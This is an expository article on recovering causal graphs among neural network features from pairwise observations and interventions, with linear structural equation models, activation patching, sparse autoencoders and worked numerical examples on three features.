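# Recovering the causal structure of neural networks from pairwise interventions on internal features

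## Causal graphs, network features and the experiments made on them

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. Biologists draw such graphs for genes, and researchers who study neural networks draw them for the quantities a network computes between its input and output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls the work on neural networks causal interpretability.

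A network has thousands or millions of internal variables, and researchers usually test them one or two at a time. They change one variable, measure the effect on another, and combine many such results into a graph. This graph may not match the one they would find by controlling all the variables at once. Theorems establish whether the two match for linear systems, in which effects simply add up, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, but trained networks are only partly linear and Gaussian.

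For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has since moved toward work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, including investigating why a model misbehaved. Such investigations also depend on claims about cause and effect inside a model.

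### Direct and total effects

The simplest mathematical form of a causal graph is the linear structural equation model. Each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term, which collects everything the listed causes leave out. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, write the whole system in one line:

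x = Bx + e

The vector x lists the variables, e lists their noise terms, and B is a matrix of weights. The entry of B in row j and column i is the direct effect of variable i on variable j, meaning how much j changes when i increases by one unit and every other variable is held fixed. A zero means no arrow runs from i to j. The noise is Gaussian when e follows a normal distribution. Means and covariances describe such a distribution completely (a covariance measures how strongly two variables vary together), so observational data from a linear Gaussian system contain no other information about it.

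Changes also travel by indirect routes. Suppose that X raises Y by 2 per unit, Y raises Z by 3 per unit, and X also raises Z directly by 1. Push X up by one unit, leave Y free to respond, and Z rises by 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. That 7 is the total effect of X on Z. The direct effect is 1, and the remaining 6 is the indirect effect. In general, the total effect is a sum over all the directed paths from one variable to the other, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The matrix of total effects is

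T = (I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

where I is the identity matrix and each power of B collects the paths with that many arrows. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is acyclic and the sum ends after finitely many terms. A transformer's forward pass, the run that turns an input into an output, is acyclic, because later layers take in only what earlier layers put out.

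Hyttinen and colleagues also relate both quantities to experiments. If an experiment sets only variable i, the response of j gives the total effect. If it sets every variable except j, the response of j to i gives the direct effect. If it sets i and only some of the variables other than j, the response reflects only the paths from i to j that avoid the other set variables, because setting a variable cuts all the arrows into it.

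### Observation, intervention and equivalent graphs

Observation records the values variables take on their own, while an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and so detaches it from its usual causes. In the linear model, an intervention replaces the variable's row in the matrix B with zeros and its noise term with the chosen value, and leaves the other rows unchanged.

The two can give different answers, since variables may vary together without either affecting the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of refusal. Suppose the activations at one layer of a language model accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request. That layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Observation cannot distinguish the two cases. Joshi and colleagues complain that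 interpretability papers often report observational evidence in causal language.

Observational data can rule out some graphs through conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, the first carries no further information about the second. In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z vary together but are independent given Y. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z, in which Y causes both X and Z, imply the same conditional independence. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences and therefore cannot be distinguished using Gaussian observational data. The graph X → Y ← Z belongs to another class because X and Z are independent in it but become dependent given Y.

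An intervention on Y distinguishes the three graphs in the class. Setting Y changes only Z in the first chain, only X in the reversed chain, and both in the fork.

### Components and features

Most language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture as a series of additions to a running vector, the residual stream, kept separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier tokens, and one feed-forward or MLP layer, which works on each token separately. These attention heads and MLP layers are the network's components, and each adds its output to the residual stream. The scores for the next token are therefore a linear sum of contributions from all the components, apart from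 a normalization step. The components themselves are nonlinear, because attention weights pass through a softmax function and the hidden units of an MLP layer, its neurons, pass through a nonlinear activation function.

Whole components are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers therefore learn finer units with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

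activation ≈ b + Dz

The columns of D are the learned directions, b is a constant vector, and z holds the coefficients, nearly all of which are zero. Each coefficient is a latent of the autoencoder and can serve as a node in a causal graph. Any internal variable used as a node is called a *feature*. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that the public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, have 32,768 features but use only 16 at any one token position. At two neighbouring layers, their reconstructions leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

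These features may not be the right nodes for a causal graph. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature can have a readable meaning, or be useful for steering a model, without being a variable that the model's own computation relies on. One concept may also split across several latents, so a latent at zero does not prove that the concept is absent. Recent work has also weakened the case against using neurons as nodes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find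 neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe. The mathematics of causal graphs is the same for either choice, but a model that is close to linear in one set of variables may be far from linear in another.

### Patching and ablation

The standard intervention on a network is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe how to do this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

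1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation, say the output of an MLP layer, with the saved value.
4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an ordinary run.

If the scores shift toward "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. Patching between the prompts cannot detect parts of the network that process only what the prompts share, such as their language and the fact that a location comes next.

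Ablation is a blunter intervention that replaces an activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with a value resampled from other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally prefer patching from a second prompt because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal range.

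Changing an autoencoder feature's coefficient and feeding the rebuilt activation back into the model also removes the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the measured effect mixes the two changes. To avoid this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe adding only the difference, D(z′ − z), to the original activation, where z′ holds the new coefficients.

With either method, the researcher normally lets everything downstream respond, so the result reflects a total effect. (Mueller and colleagues call it an indirect effect, because they think of it as the part of the *input's* influence that passes through the changed variable.) Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching of components may not distinguish a case where component A affects C only through B from one where A affects C directly while B also receives A's output and amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching separates these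 cases by letting the change in A reach a single chosen target while holding all the other routes at their original values.

### Three experiments on pairs

"Pairwise" can refer to different experiments, and a theorem about one may not hold for the others. The table compares them with the joint intervention, in which a researcher sets many variables at once.

| Experiment | The researcher sets | The researcher records | Does it yield what a joint experiment would? |
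|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise observation | nothing | two variables together | Do the records of all pairs determine as much of the graph as a record of all variables together? |
| Set-one-read-one | one variable | one other variable | Do the effects for all ordered pairs determine the direct effects that a joint intervention would measure? |
| Double intervention | two variables | a third variable or the output | Do the effects of setting pairs predict the effect of setting many variables? |
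| Joint intervention | many variables, up to all but the one it reads | the remaining variable or the output | (the standard of comparison) |

All four fit a scheme from Hyttinen and colleagues, which sorts the variables in an experiment into those it sets, those it records and those it leaves hidden. In a set-one-read-one experiment, every variable outside the pair is hidden but still responds and passes its response on. Identifiability theorems, which establish when the evidence allows only one answer, specify how much a researcher can still work out in the linear case. When effects are not additive, two changes made together may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

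Intervening on pairs is appealing partly because there are far fewer pairs than subsets. A token position with 16 active features has 120 pairs but 65,536 possible subsets, though the full dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. Changing only two features may also keep activations more realistic. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that even a clean edit can leave an activation outside the range that occurs naturally in the model, and changing many features at once presumably makes this more likely.

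### What sets a network apart

Most of the theory of causal discovery was developed for systems that are hard to measure and harder to manipulate, but neural networks are easy to measure and manipulate. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages over studying a brain: researchers have all the connections and their exact strengths, can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, can switch any neuron off or force it to a value, and can return to the identical network the next day. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast with the weather and the economy.

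Reading every activation takes no extra computation, since the network has to compute them all to produce an output. Researchers can therefore set one feature to a new value and measure the response of every feature downstream of it in a single run. For 16 features, this takes 16 runs per input, whereas setting one feature and reading only one other in each run would take 240. Researchers also don't have to observe a network two features at a time, so the recording limits that make overlapping partial datasets a practical problem in other sciences hardly arise.

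The noise terms also need a new interpretation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network as a causal model and observes that it has no randomness of its own, since the input and the intervention determine everything that follows. The variation comes from the inputs. A feature's "noise term" is then whatever changes in it from one input to the next that the other features in the graph do not account for. This remainder need not be normally distributed, and the remainders of two features need not be independent. If both features respond to French text and no node in the graph represents French, their noise terms will be correlated, as they would be under an unmeasured common cause in medicine or economics.

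Geiger and colleagues observe that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They do not know the effective graph among features, which shows which features directly affect which others, and how strongly, over the inputs of interest. This graph cannot be read directly from the weights, because a feature is usually spread over many neurons and the nonlinear steps between layers can make its influence on a later feature differ from one input to another. Li describes the common shortcut, an attribution graph, which takes the derivative of each later feature's score with respect to each earlier feature's coefficient at a given input. The derivative gives a first-order estimate of the effect of changing the coefficient. Running the model again with the coefficient changed gives the exact effect for that input and that change.

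### The running example

Three features are enough to compare the experiments. Call them A, B and C, and let them obey

A = e_A

B = 0.8 A + e_B

C = 0.3 A + 0.5 B + e_C

The direct effects are 0.8 from A to B, 0.3 from A to C and 0.5 from B to C. The matrix B, which is distinct from the feature B, contains these three effects. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1.

The researcher does not know any of these numbers, or that the three variances are equal. Knowing that they are equal might help, since restrictions on the noise variances could in principle make a model identifiable from observation under weaker conditions (*Estimation Rates for Sparse Linear Cyclic Causal Models*, 2019). Layer order may help as well. If A is in an early layer, B in a middle one and C in a late one, knowing this reduces the number of possible arrows within a single run from six to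 three.

With only three features, setting A and B together and reading C is a joint intervention, because it sets every feature except the one it reads. With four or more, double and joint interventions differ, because a double intervention leaves at least one other feature unset.

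## What observing variables in pairs can establish

Observing variables in pairs is the least demanding of the experiments. If the system is Gaussian, observing every pair gives the same information as observing all the variables together.

### The covariance argument

Suppose p variables have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The probability density at a point x is

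f(x) = (2π)^(−p/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Apart from x, the formula contains only μ and Σ. Each entry of μ is the average of one variable. Each entry of Σ is the average of the product (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), which a researcher can compute from records of variables i and j alone. The pairs therefore determine μ and Σ, and these determine the whole joint distribution. Any conclusion about the causal graph that follows from observing all the variables together also follows from observing them in pairs.

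A Gaussian distribution over 16 features is fully determined by 16 means, 16 variances and 120 covariances, and observing the features in pairs gives all 152 numbers. By contrast, an arbitrary joint distribution over 16 binary variables has 65,535 free parameters, and observing the variables in pairs gives only 136 constraints on them.

### Reading direct links from covariances

In the running example, the weights are 0.8 (A→B), 0.3 (A→C) and 0.5 (B→C), and every noise variance is 1. *Graphical Models* (Shalizi, 2016) gives rules, originally from the geneticist Sewall Wright, for calculating covariances from such weights. The covariance of two variables is a sum with one term for each path between them, excluding paths on which two arrows meet head to head. Each term is the product of the weights along the path and the variance of the variable where the path's arrows begin.

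B and C have two such paths. The direct arrow contributes 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82, since B has variance 1.64, and the path through their common cause A contributes 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24. Their covariance is 1.06. The full matrix is

| Σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.06 | 1.74 |

All three pairs vary together, which would also happen if one of the arrows were missing. The inverse of the matrix is more informative. Vinci, Dasarathy and Allen (2019), in *Graph quilting*, state the rule for Gaussian variables: an entry of the inverse is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. Here the inverse is

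| Σ⁻¹ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.73 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| B | −0.65 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.50 | 1 |

The partial correlation between two variables is their correlation with the other variables held constant. It equals the pair's off-diagonal entry, with the sign reversed, divided by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries. The partial correlation is 0.44 for A and B, 0.23 for A and C, and 0.45 for B and C.

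Now delete the arrow from A to C. The variance of C falls to 1.41, its covariance with B to 0.82 and its covariance with A to 0.4. A and C still have an ordinary correlation of 0.34, because A affects C through B. Their covariance given B is

0.4 − (0.8 × 0.82) / 1.64 = 0

so the partial correlation vanishes. As Vinci and colleagues point out, checking whether two variables are independent given a third takes only the three pairs.

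But a nonzero entry in the inverse does not always mean there is an arrow. If the researcher deletes A → B instead, A and B become independent causes of C, and their covariance is zero. Their entry in the inverse is still 0.15, because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is held constant. The researcher has to look at both the covariance matrix and its inverse to see that the arrow is missing.

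### Six orderings that fit the same numbers

The covariances show which variables are directly linked, but not which way the arrows point. We can put the three features in any order, regress each one on those before it, and use the regression coefficients as weights and the residual variances as noise variances. The resulting model reproduces Σ exactly. Each row below gives a model that reproduces Σ up to rounding.

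| Causal order | Weights | Noise variances of A, B, C | Change in C if A is set one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | A→B 0.80, A→C 0.30, B→C 0.50 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B | A→C 0.70, A→B 0.52, C→B 0.40 | 1, 0.80, 1.25 | 0.7 |
| B, A, C | B→A 0.49, A→C 0.30, B→C 0.50 | 0.61, 1.64, 1 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | B→C 0.65, B→A 0.38, C→A 0.17 | 0.58, 1.64, 1.05 | 0 |
| C, A, B | C→A 0.40, A→B 0.52, C→B 0.40 | 0.72, 0.80, 1.74 | 0 |
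| C, B, A | C→B 0.61, B→A 0.38, C→A 0.17 | 0.58, 0.99, 1.74 | 0 |

The last column shows why direction matters, since six models that produce the same observations differ in whether changing A affects C. Observing the variables jointly can't distinguish the models either, because it yields the same Σ. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2012) notes that any joint distribution is compatible with every fully connected acyclic graph. Interventions shrink the set of candidates, as *Jointly interventional and observational data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) shows for Gaussian models.

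Without the arrow from A to C, the running example is the chain A → B → C, whose Markov equivalence class has three members. The fully connected graphs still fit, because adding arrows to a graph never worsens the fit, as Gamella, Taeb and colleagues (2022) show in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions*. They identify the equivalence class as the sparsest graphs that fit. This requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

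If the direct effect of A on C were −0.4, it would cancel the effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through B. A and C would then look independent, and a researcher would infer A → B ← C. Peters and Bühlmann simulated such a system 100 times, and two standard search methods returned this wrong graph every time.

Layer order removes much of the difficulty in a transformer. If A, B and C are in successive layers, only the first row of the table remains possible, and regressing C on A and B gives the direct effects 0.3 and 0.5 without any intervention. But the regression is correct only if the noise terms are independent. If an unrecorded property of the text, such as being in French, gives the noise in B and C a covariance of 0.2, the same regression gives 0.14 for A and 0.7 for B, whether the features are recorded in pairs or all together.

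### Equal noise variances

Only the true model in the table has equal noise variances. Peters and Bühlmann prove that, in general, a researcher who knows that a linear Gaussian acyclic system has equal noise variances can identify the whole graph and all the weights from observation.

In the example, comparing variances gives the order. Each feature has noise of variance 1, and a feature with causes also inherits variance from them. The feature with the smallest variance must therefore come first. This is A, whose variance is 1, compared with 1.64 for B and 1.74 for C. Holding A constant leaves B with a variance of 1 and C with 1.25, so B comes next. The argument uses only covariances, so observing features in pairs is still as good as observing them jointly, and either now determines the direction of the arrows.

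Peters and Bühlmann also tested their method when the assumption is slightly wrong, by simulating systems of 10 variables with 500 samples each and letting the noise variances spread out around 1. The method became less accurate gradually as the spread grew, and even with a wide spread it did no worse than the PC algorithm, a standard method based on conditional independence tests. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) extends the theorem to some systems with unequal variances.

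The assumption seems hard to justify for features of a network, because they have no natural unit. Doubling one column of an autoencoder's dictionary and halving the matching coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but divides that feature's noise variance by four.

### Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise

When the noise is not Gaussian, covariances no longer capture the whole distribution, and the information they leave out can reveal causal direction. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) shows that observing the variables jointly then identifies the full graph and every weight. The model, called LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), requires independent noise terms and no unrecorded common causes.

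Two variables are enough to see how it works. Let A and the noise in B be uniform, so that every value between two limits is equally likely, and fit the arrow the wrong way round, from B to A. According to the formula in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013), the reversed weight is 0.8 / 1.64 = 0.49, as in the third row of the table. The leftover part of A is then

A − 0.49 B = 0.61 A − 0.49 e_B

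which is uncorrelated with B. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, and the reversed model is as good as the true one. For uniform variables it isn't. When B takes its highest possible value, A and e_B must both be at their upper limits, so the leftover can take only one value. When B is near zero, the leftover varies widely. The supposed noise depends on the supposed cause, which the model forbids, and the researcher can reject that direction. A linear relation between two variables passes this test in both directions only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

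The general principle is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Two weighted sums cannot be independent if they share a non-Gaussian component (*AdaPS-LiNGAM*, 2026).

For larger systems, Shimizu and colleagues use independent component analysis, which recovers independent non-Gaussian sources from their mixtures. The observed variables are mixtures of the noise terms, x = Te, where T is the matrix of total effects. The method estimates the inverse of T, but with its rows arbitrarily ordered and scaled. The correct order is the only one that leaves no zeros on the diagonal. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then fixes the scale, and subtracting the resulting matrix from the identity matrix gives the direct effects. In simulations with up to eight variables, the estimates often failed on small samples and were nearly perfect on large ones.

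Pairs and joint observation may now part company. A researcher who keeps only the covariance of each pair throws away all the information about direction. One who keeps the full distribution of each pair can still orient A → B. The pair B and C is harder, because A affects both, and a record of B and C alone leaves A out. In terms of the noise,

B = 0.8 e_A + e_B

C = 0.7 e_A + 0.5 e_B + e_C

Regressing C on B leaves the residual 0.18 e_A − 0.15 e_B + e_C, which shares two components with B. Regressing B on C also leaves a residual that shares components with C, so the two-variable test rejects both directions. A researcher who also records A can first remove its contribution and then find that B → C. A more sophisticated method might combine the three pair distributions, which constrain one another in a linear model, but the covariance argument no longer guarantees that they contain all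 the information.

Observing variables in pairs establishes the most when the graph is a polytree, meaning that it has no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored. At most one path then joins any two variables. If two arrows meet head to head on that path, the variables at its ends are uncorrelated; otherwise their correlation is the product of the correlations along the path. The running example is a polytree if A → C is removed, and the correlation of 0.34 between A and C is then the product of 0.62 for A and B and 0.54 for B and C. The strongest correlations therefore show which variables are directly linked. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Polytree Models* (2022) finds the links this way and then orients them using higher moments, which are averages of products of three or more factors. Dhir and Lee (2019), in *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery*,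 use two-variable tests of direction to narrow down the graphs that fit several partly overlapping datasets.

LiNGAM is designed for non-Gaussian data, and an autoencoder feature is non-Gaussian because it is zero at nearly every token. However, the French example violates LiNGAM's assumption that the noise terms are independent. Shimizu and colleagues suggest checking whether the recovered components are independent, but they add that observation can never fully confirm the assumptions and that only experiments can verify a causal model.

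### Exclusive-or

Observing variables in pairs can also miss a dependence altogether. *Learning from Pairwise Marginal Independencies* (Textor, Idelberger and Liśkiewicz, 2015) gives the standard example. Let Y and W be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let X be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In any pair of the three variables, all four combinations are equally likely, so every pair is independent. Yet any two of the variables determine the third, so only four of the eight possible triples occur.

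Joint observation reveals the dependence at once. It does not reveal the direction, because each variable is the exclusive-or of the other two.

Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data*, treat separate records of the effect with each cause as sufficient when there are two on-off causes. They count four equations, from the effect's dependence on each cause alone, and four unknowns. But one of the equations follows from the other three, so the four don't always determine the unknowns. For example, if the causes are independent fair coin flips, an effect that is their exclusive-or gives the same pairwise data as an effect that is a third independent coin flip. They acknowledge that with more causes, the unknowns grow exponentially and the equations only linearly.

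Continuous variables that look Gaussian can behave in the same way. Suppose A and B are independent draws from a Gaussian centred at zero. C takes its magnitude from a third independent draw, and is positive when A and B have the same sign and negative when they differ. Every pair is then independent and jointly Gaussian, but the three variables are not jointly Gaussian, because their product is never negative. The covariance argument requires all the variables to be jointly Gaussian, and checking every pair does not establish this.

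### Keeping only yes or no

Researchers sometimes test only whether the two variables in each pair are independent. These tests are easier and need less data than tests of conditional independence. Textor and colleagues worked out how much of the causal structure one can recover from the results.

Again assuming that no effects cancel, two variables in an acyclic graph are dependent when they share an ancestor, counting each variable as its own ancestor. If A and C are independent but both depend on B, only A → B ← C fits. The running example is the worst case because every pair is dependent, which is true of 15 of the 25 acyclic graphs on three nodes. The covariances would narrow these to six, or to three if there is no arrow from A to C. Knowing only which pairs are dependent doesn't reveal whether that arrow exists, since A is upstream of C either way. Markham, Deligeorgaki and colleagues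 (2022), in *A Transformational Characterization of Unconditionally Equivalent Bayesian Networks*, prove that adding an arrow from a variable to one already downstream of it never changes which pairs are dependent.

Textor and colleagues count causal orders, which record only whether one variable is upstream of another. When every pair of variables is dependent, one variable must be upstream of all the others. This leaves 9 of 19 possible orders for three variables and about 445 billion of 6.6 trillion for ten. The reduction for ten variables is about 15-fold, but far too many orders remain to test.

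Most patterns of pairwise dependence cannot arise from an acyclic graph on the observed variables alone. If the names of the variables are ignored, there are 11,716,571 connected patterns among ten variables. Only 7,799 of them can arise from such a graph, and 366 arise from exactly one graph. Any other pattern points to an unrecorded common cause or a mistaken test. *Combinatorial and algebraic perspectives on the marginal independence structure of Bayesian networks* (Deligeorgaki, Markham and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches only among the possible patterns. On simulated Gaussian data from fairly sparse or fairly dense graphs, the method recovered the true pattern more often than separate pairwise tests did.

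### Mismatched and missing pairs

The covariance argument also assumes that every pair comes from the same distribution. Suppose a researcher measures A with B and B with C on one collection of text, but A with C on another, and finds a covariance of −0.4 there. This is a correlation of about −0.3, which looks unremarkable. Combined with the other numbers, though, it gives A − B + C a variance of

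1 + 1.64 + 1.74 − 1.6 − 0.8 − 2.12 = −0.14

which is impossible. A covariance matrix has to be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. With the other five numbers fixed, the covariance of A and C must lie between −0.28 and 1.32. A mismatch within this range would raise no alarm and would simply produce a wrong graph.

Sampling error can have the same effect even when the distributions match. Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Graphical Model Inference with Erosely Measured Data*, describe a gene-expression dataset in which some pairs of genes have 1,018 joint measurements and others have none. They replace an impossible matrix with a nearby valid one, changing the covariances with the most data least. They also measure the uncertainty of each link separately. In a simulation with uneven samples, a method that treated every pair as if it had the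 smallest sample size found no links, while a common method that ignored the unevenness found many false ones.

If two variables are never measured together, the graph is generally no longer identifiable. In the running example, any covariance for A and C within the permitted range gives a valid matrix. Filling the gap with zero would produce a partial correlation of −0.64, when the true value is 0.23. Vinci and colleagues fill such gaps by assuming that unmeasured pairs have no direct link, and they prove that this recovers the graph exactly if the assumption is true. The assumption is false in the running example, so the method would fill in 0.52 instead of 0.7 and erase the link between A and C. In larger graphs, the error also affects other links. If the fifth and sixth nodes of a ten-node chain are never measured together, the method cuts the chain there and adds false links elsewhere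 to account for the remaining correlations. It almost never misses a true link between variables that were measured together.

Recording all the features of a network on the same tokens avoids mismatched and missing pairs, but rare features are still seldom active together. If 16 of 32,768 features are active at each token, two features are active together at most 120 million times in a million tokens, and there are 537 million possible pairs. At least three-quarters of the pairs are therefore never active together, and their covariances are estimated only from tokens where at least one of the two features is zero.

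## What intervening on one variable and reading another can establish

Six models of the running example fit the observational data equally well but do not all predict the same change in C when a researcher changes A. Setting A and reading C measures that change. In a linear system, the results for all ordered pairs of variables determine every direct effect, so intervening on several variables at once would add no information about the arrows.

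### From total effects to direct effects

Start from x = Bx + e. Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = e, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − B gives

x = (I − B)⁻¹e = Te

The entry of T in row j and column i is the amount by which xⱼ rises when eᵢ rises by one unit. In an acyclic system no change in variable i ever comes back to it. Raising eᵢ by one therefore raises xᵢ by exactly one, and the entry equals the total effect that a set-one-read-one experiment measures. Since T is the inverse of I − B, the inverse of T is I − B, and so

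B = I − T⁻¹

In the running example, the researcher sets A one unit higher and finds that B rises by 0.8. Another experiment finds that C rises by 0.7 when A does, and a third that C rises by 0.5 when B does. The three experiments in the opposite direction find no effect. The results fill in the matrix T:

| T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |

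Its inverse is

| T⁻¹ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting this inverse from the identity matrix gives the direct effects 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. For A and C, the calculation is 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the total effect minus the part that travels through B. In a larger system, using the inverse removes the effects of all indirect routes at once.

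This derivation doesn't depend on the distribution of the noise, Gaussian or otherwise, because each entry of T is a difference between two averages. The noise terms don't have to be independent either. When French text gave the noise in B and C a covariance of 0.2, regressing C on A and B returned 0.14 and 0.7 for the direct effects of A and B. The experiments still return 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, because setting B without regard to the text breaks the link between B and French. Inverting T then gives the correct direct effects, 0.3 and 0.5.

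Once the direct effects are known, a researcher can also detect the hidden common cause from observational data. *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) calculates the covariance matrix of the noise as (I − B)Σ(I − B)ᵀ, where the matrix B contains the direct effects and Σ is the covariance matrix of the observed variables. In the French example, the covariance of variables B and C is 1.26. The direct effects account for 1.06 of it, and the hidden common cause, French, accounts for the remaining 0.2. This step requires data recorded without intervening on either variable.

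### Systems with feedback

A forward pass has no loops, but many other systems do, such as gene networks. Suppose gene X raises gene Y by 0.5 per unit and Y raises X by 0.4 per unit. One unit of outside input to X travels round the loop and adds another 0.2 to X, then 0.04, and so on, so X settles at 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and Y at 0.625. But an experimenter who sets X to 1 holds it there, so Y rises by only 0.5. The measured effect of i on j is therefore Tⱼᵢ / Tᵢᵢ, which here is 0.625 / 1.25 = 0.5.

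Let M be the matrix of measured effects, with ones on its diagonal. Its inverse equals I − B except that some unknown constant multiplies each row. The diagonal of I − B contains only ones, so dividing each row of M⁻¹ by its own diagonal entry removes the constants. For any two different variables i and j,

Bⱼᵢ = −(M⁻¹)ⱼᵢ / (M⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

For the two genes, both diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are 1.25, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.5 for the effect of Y on X and −0.625 for the effect of X on Y. Dividing the off-diagonal entries by 1.25 and reversing their signs gives the correct effects, 0.4 and 0.5. The acyclic formula would give 0.5 and 0.625. In an acyclic system every diagonal entry is 1, so the two formulas agree.

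### The pair condition

Hyttinen and colleagues give a rule, the pair condition, for which experiments are needed. For every ordered pair of variables, the researcher must set the first and read the second in at least one experiment, and may set other variables in that experiment too. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) presented an earlier version of the algorithm and suggested using such a condition to choose the next experiment.

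The proof that the condition suffices builds large experiments out of small ones. Setting an additional variable blocks the paths that run through it. In the running example, the effect of A on C is 0.7 when the researcher sets only A. It is 0.3 when the researcher sets B as well, and the difference is the effect of A on B times the effect of B on C:

0.7 = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5

Equations of this kind let researchers calculate the results of a third experiment from the results of any two, without running it. The third experiment sets every variable that either of the first two set. Repeating this step eventually gives the results of an experiment that sets every variable except one, and the effects in that experiment are the direct effects on the remaining variable.

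The condition is sufficient even if the system has loops and hidden common causes. In their paper on overlapping data sets, Hyttinen and colleagues prove that it also suffices when each experiment leaves the other variables unrecorded. Six laboratories could each study one ordered pair of A, B and C, and their six results would determine all the arrows. The theorem assumes that no set of feedback paths from a variable to itself adds up to exactly 1, which is always true of an acyclic system.

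*Supplementary Material for 'Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models'* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows that the condition is necessary in the worst case by comparing two systems. In the first, a one-unit increase in i raises j by one unit, and each variable has independent noise with variance 1. In the second, neither variable affects the other, but a hidden common cause gives their noise terms a covariance of 1, and the noise in j has variance 2. Without intervention, the variances and covariance are the same in both systems. Setting j makes the two variables uncorrelated in both. The systems can be distinguished only by setting i and reading j. In other cases, connections to further variables sometimes supply the missing information.

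Leaving one pair untested can also make it impossible to determine the direct effect for another pair that the researcher did test. Suppose no experiment sets B and reads C, and hidden common causes are possible. The remaining experiments establish only that the direct effect of A on C, plus 0.8 times the direct effect of B on C, equals 0.7. The true values of 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy this, but so do 0.7 and 0, or −0.1 and 1.

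In a transformer, a known layer order halves the number of ordered pairs that need an experiment.

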